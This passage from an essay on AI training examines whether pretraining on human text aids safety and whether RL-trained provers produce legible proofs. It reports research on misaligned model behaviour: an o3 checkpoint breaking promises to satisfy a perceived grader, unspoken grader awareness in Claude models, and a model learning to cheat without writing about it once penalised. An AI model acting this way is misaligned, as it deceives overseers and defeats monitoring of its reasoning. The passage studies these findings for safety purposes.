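Humans are a possible counterexample. Byrnes thinks the brain also learns by a form of reinforcement learning, yet people often care about each other, which Byrnes attributes partly to innate social drives, such as the wish to be liked. An AI's reward could include something similar, but Byrnes presents this as a research direction without a finished design. A critic asked what would happen if an AI's circumstances changed faster than its developers could edit its reward.

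### Is human text a safety asset?

If Byrnes is right about where current models get their tendencies, human text teaches a model dangerous skills but also gives it concepts such as honesty, promises and harm before any training with rewards. Developers can then describe the behavior they want in a sentence. They can't do this with AlphaGeometry, because its vocabulary has no words for conduct.

Small differences at the start of RL can become large ones. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this "rich-get-richer". If training multiplies the odds of a good habit by ten, a habit present in 1% of attempts rises to about 9%, while one present in 10% rises to about 53%. On this account, pretraining that makes good behaviour common helps more than its immediate effect suggests. This would fit the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which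 stories about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices, although that experiment did not include RL.

Training on human text also makes some safety tests possible. Højmark and colleagues could change o3's beliefs about its grader because o3 could learn from English documents and already had concepts of a user, a developer and a grader. The same method would not work on a system without language. They warn that very large amounts of RL might reshape a model's internal concepts until such documents no longer match them.

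Human text also teaches a model what a grader is, and that knowledge is one of the conditions for reward seeking. The boat-racing program could not seek reward in Meinke's sense, but a model that has learned about tests, examiners and training runs can. Whether this risk outweighs the benefit of being able to instruct the model probably depends on what the later training rewards. The late o3 checkpoint had been trained on plenty of human text, yet it broke its promise in 87% of attempts when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished.

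### Can people read the results?

AlphaGeometry shows that readable proofs don't require human text, since a coach of the US olympiad team could follow its proofs even though its network was not trained on English. The proofs are readable because of the formal language. People wrote the engine's rules as steps that a geometry student would recognise, and the network can only add points to the diagram between those steps.

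Lean's language is more flexible, so it guarantees less. AlphaProof's odd use of induction was one sign of this. Lean makes Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, trustworthy but not understandable. Reading its 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

OpenAI's October 2026 proofs are laborious to check, even though general models write in ordinary mathematical English. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the zeros of the zeta function has 199 pages. The one on Hilbert's tenth problem has 62 and relies on two other new papers from the same release. Only ten of the results came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts, so readers can rarely see how the model reached a proof. This doesn't show that the arguments are more obscure than those in a long human paper, and the paper on the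 zeta function explains its main contribution simply, as making two existing methods compatible.

Bessis complains in *The fall of the theorem economy* that human mathematicians already earn prestige mainly by proving hard theorems, while "definitions are worth zero points" and explaining things counts against them. A reward from Lean's kernel has the same bias, more strongly, since a clear proof and a baffling one of the same theorem both pass. AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic favours short proofs, which are not always clear.

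RL can also make a model's explanations worse. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and co-workers at OpenAI trained models to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded them only for correct answers. The solutions became harder for people to check, and reviewers with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes. Training the model to convince a smaller verifier restored much of the clarity but made the model somewhat less accurate.

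DeepSeek had a similar problem in 2025 with R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL without fine-tuning on worked solutions. It became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. R1-Zero had learned to write from human text, but its RL rewards did not encourage readable writing. For the next version, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language.

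Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, so its reasoning may be readable and still leave out something important. They cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning increased during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

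Punishing a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. This doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof, because its kernel checks only the proof and not the reasoning that led to it. But Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show why the model wrote it, or what the model would do in a task without an exact checker.
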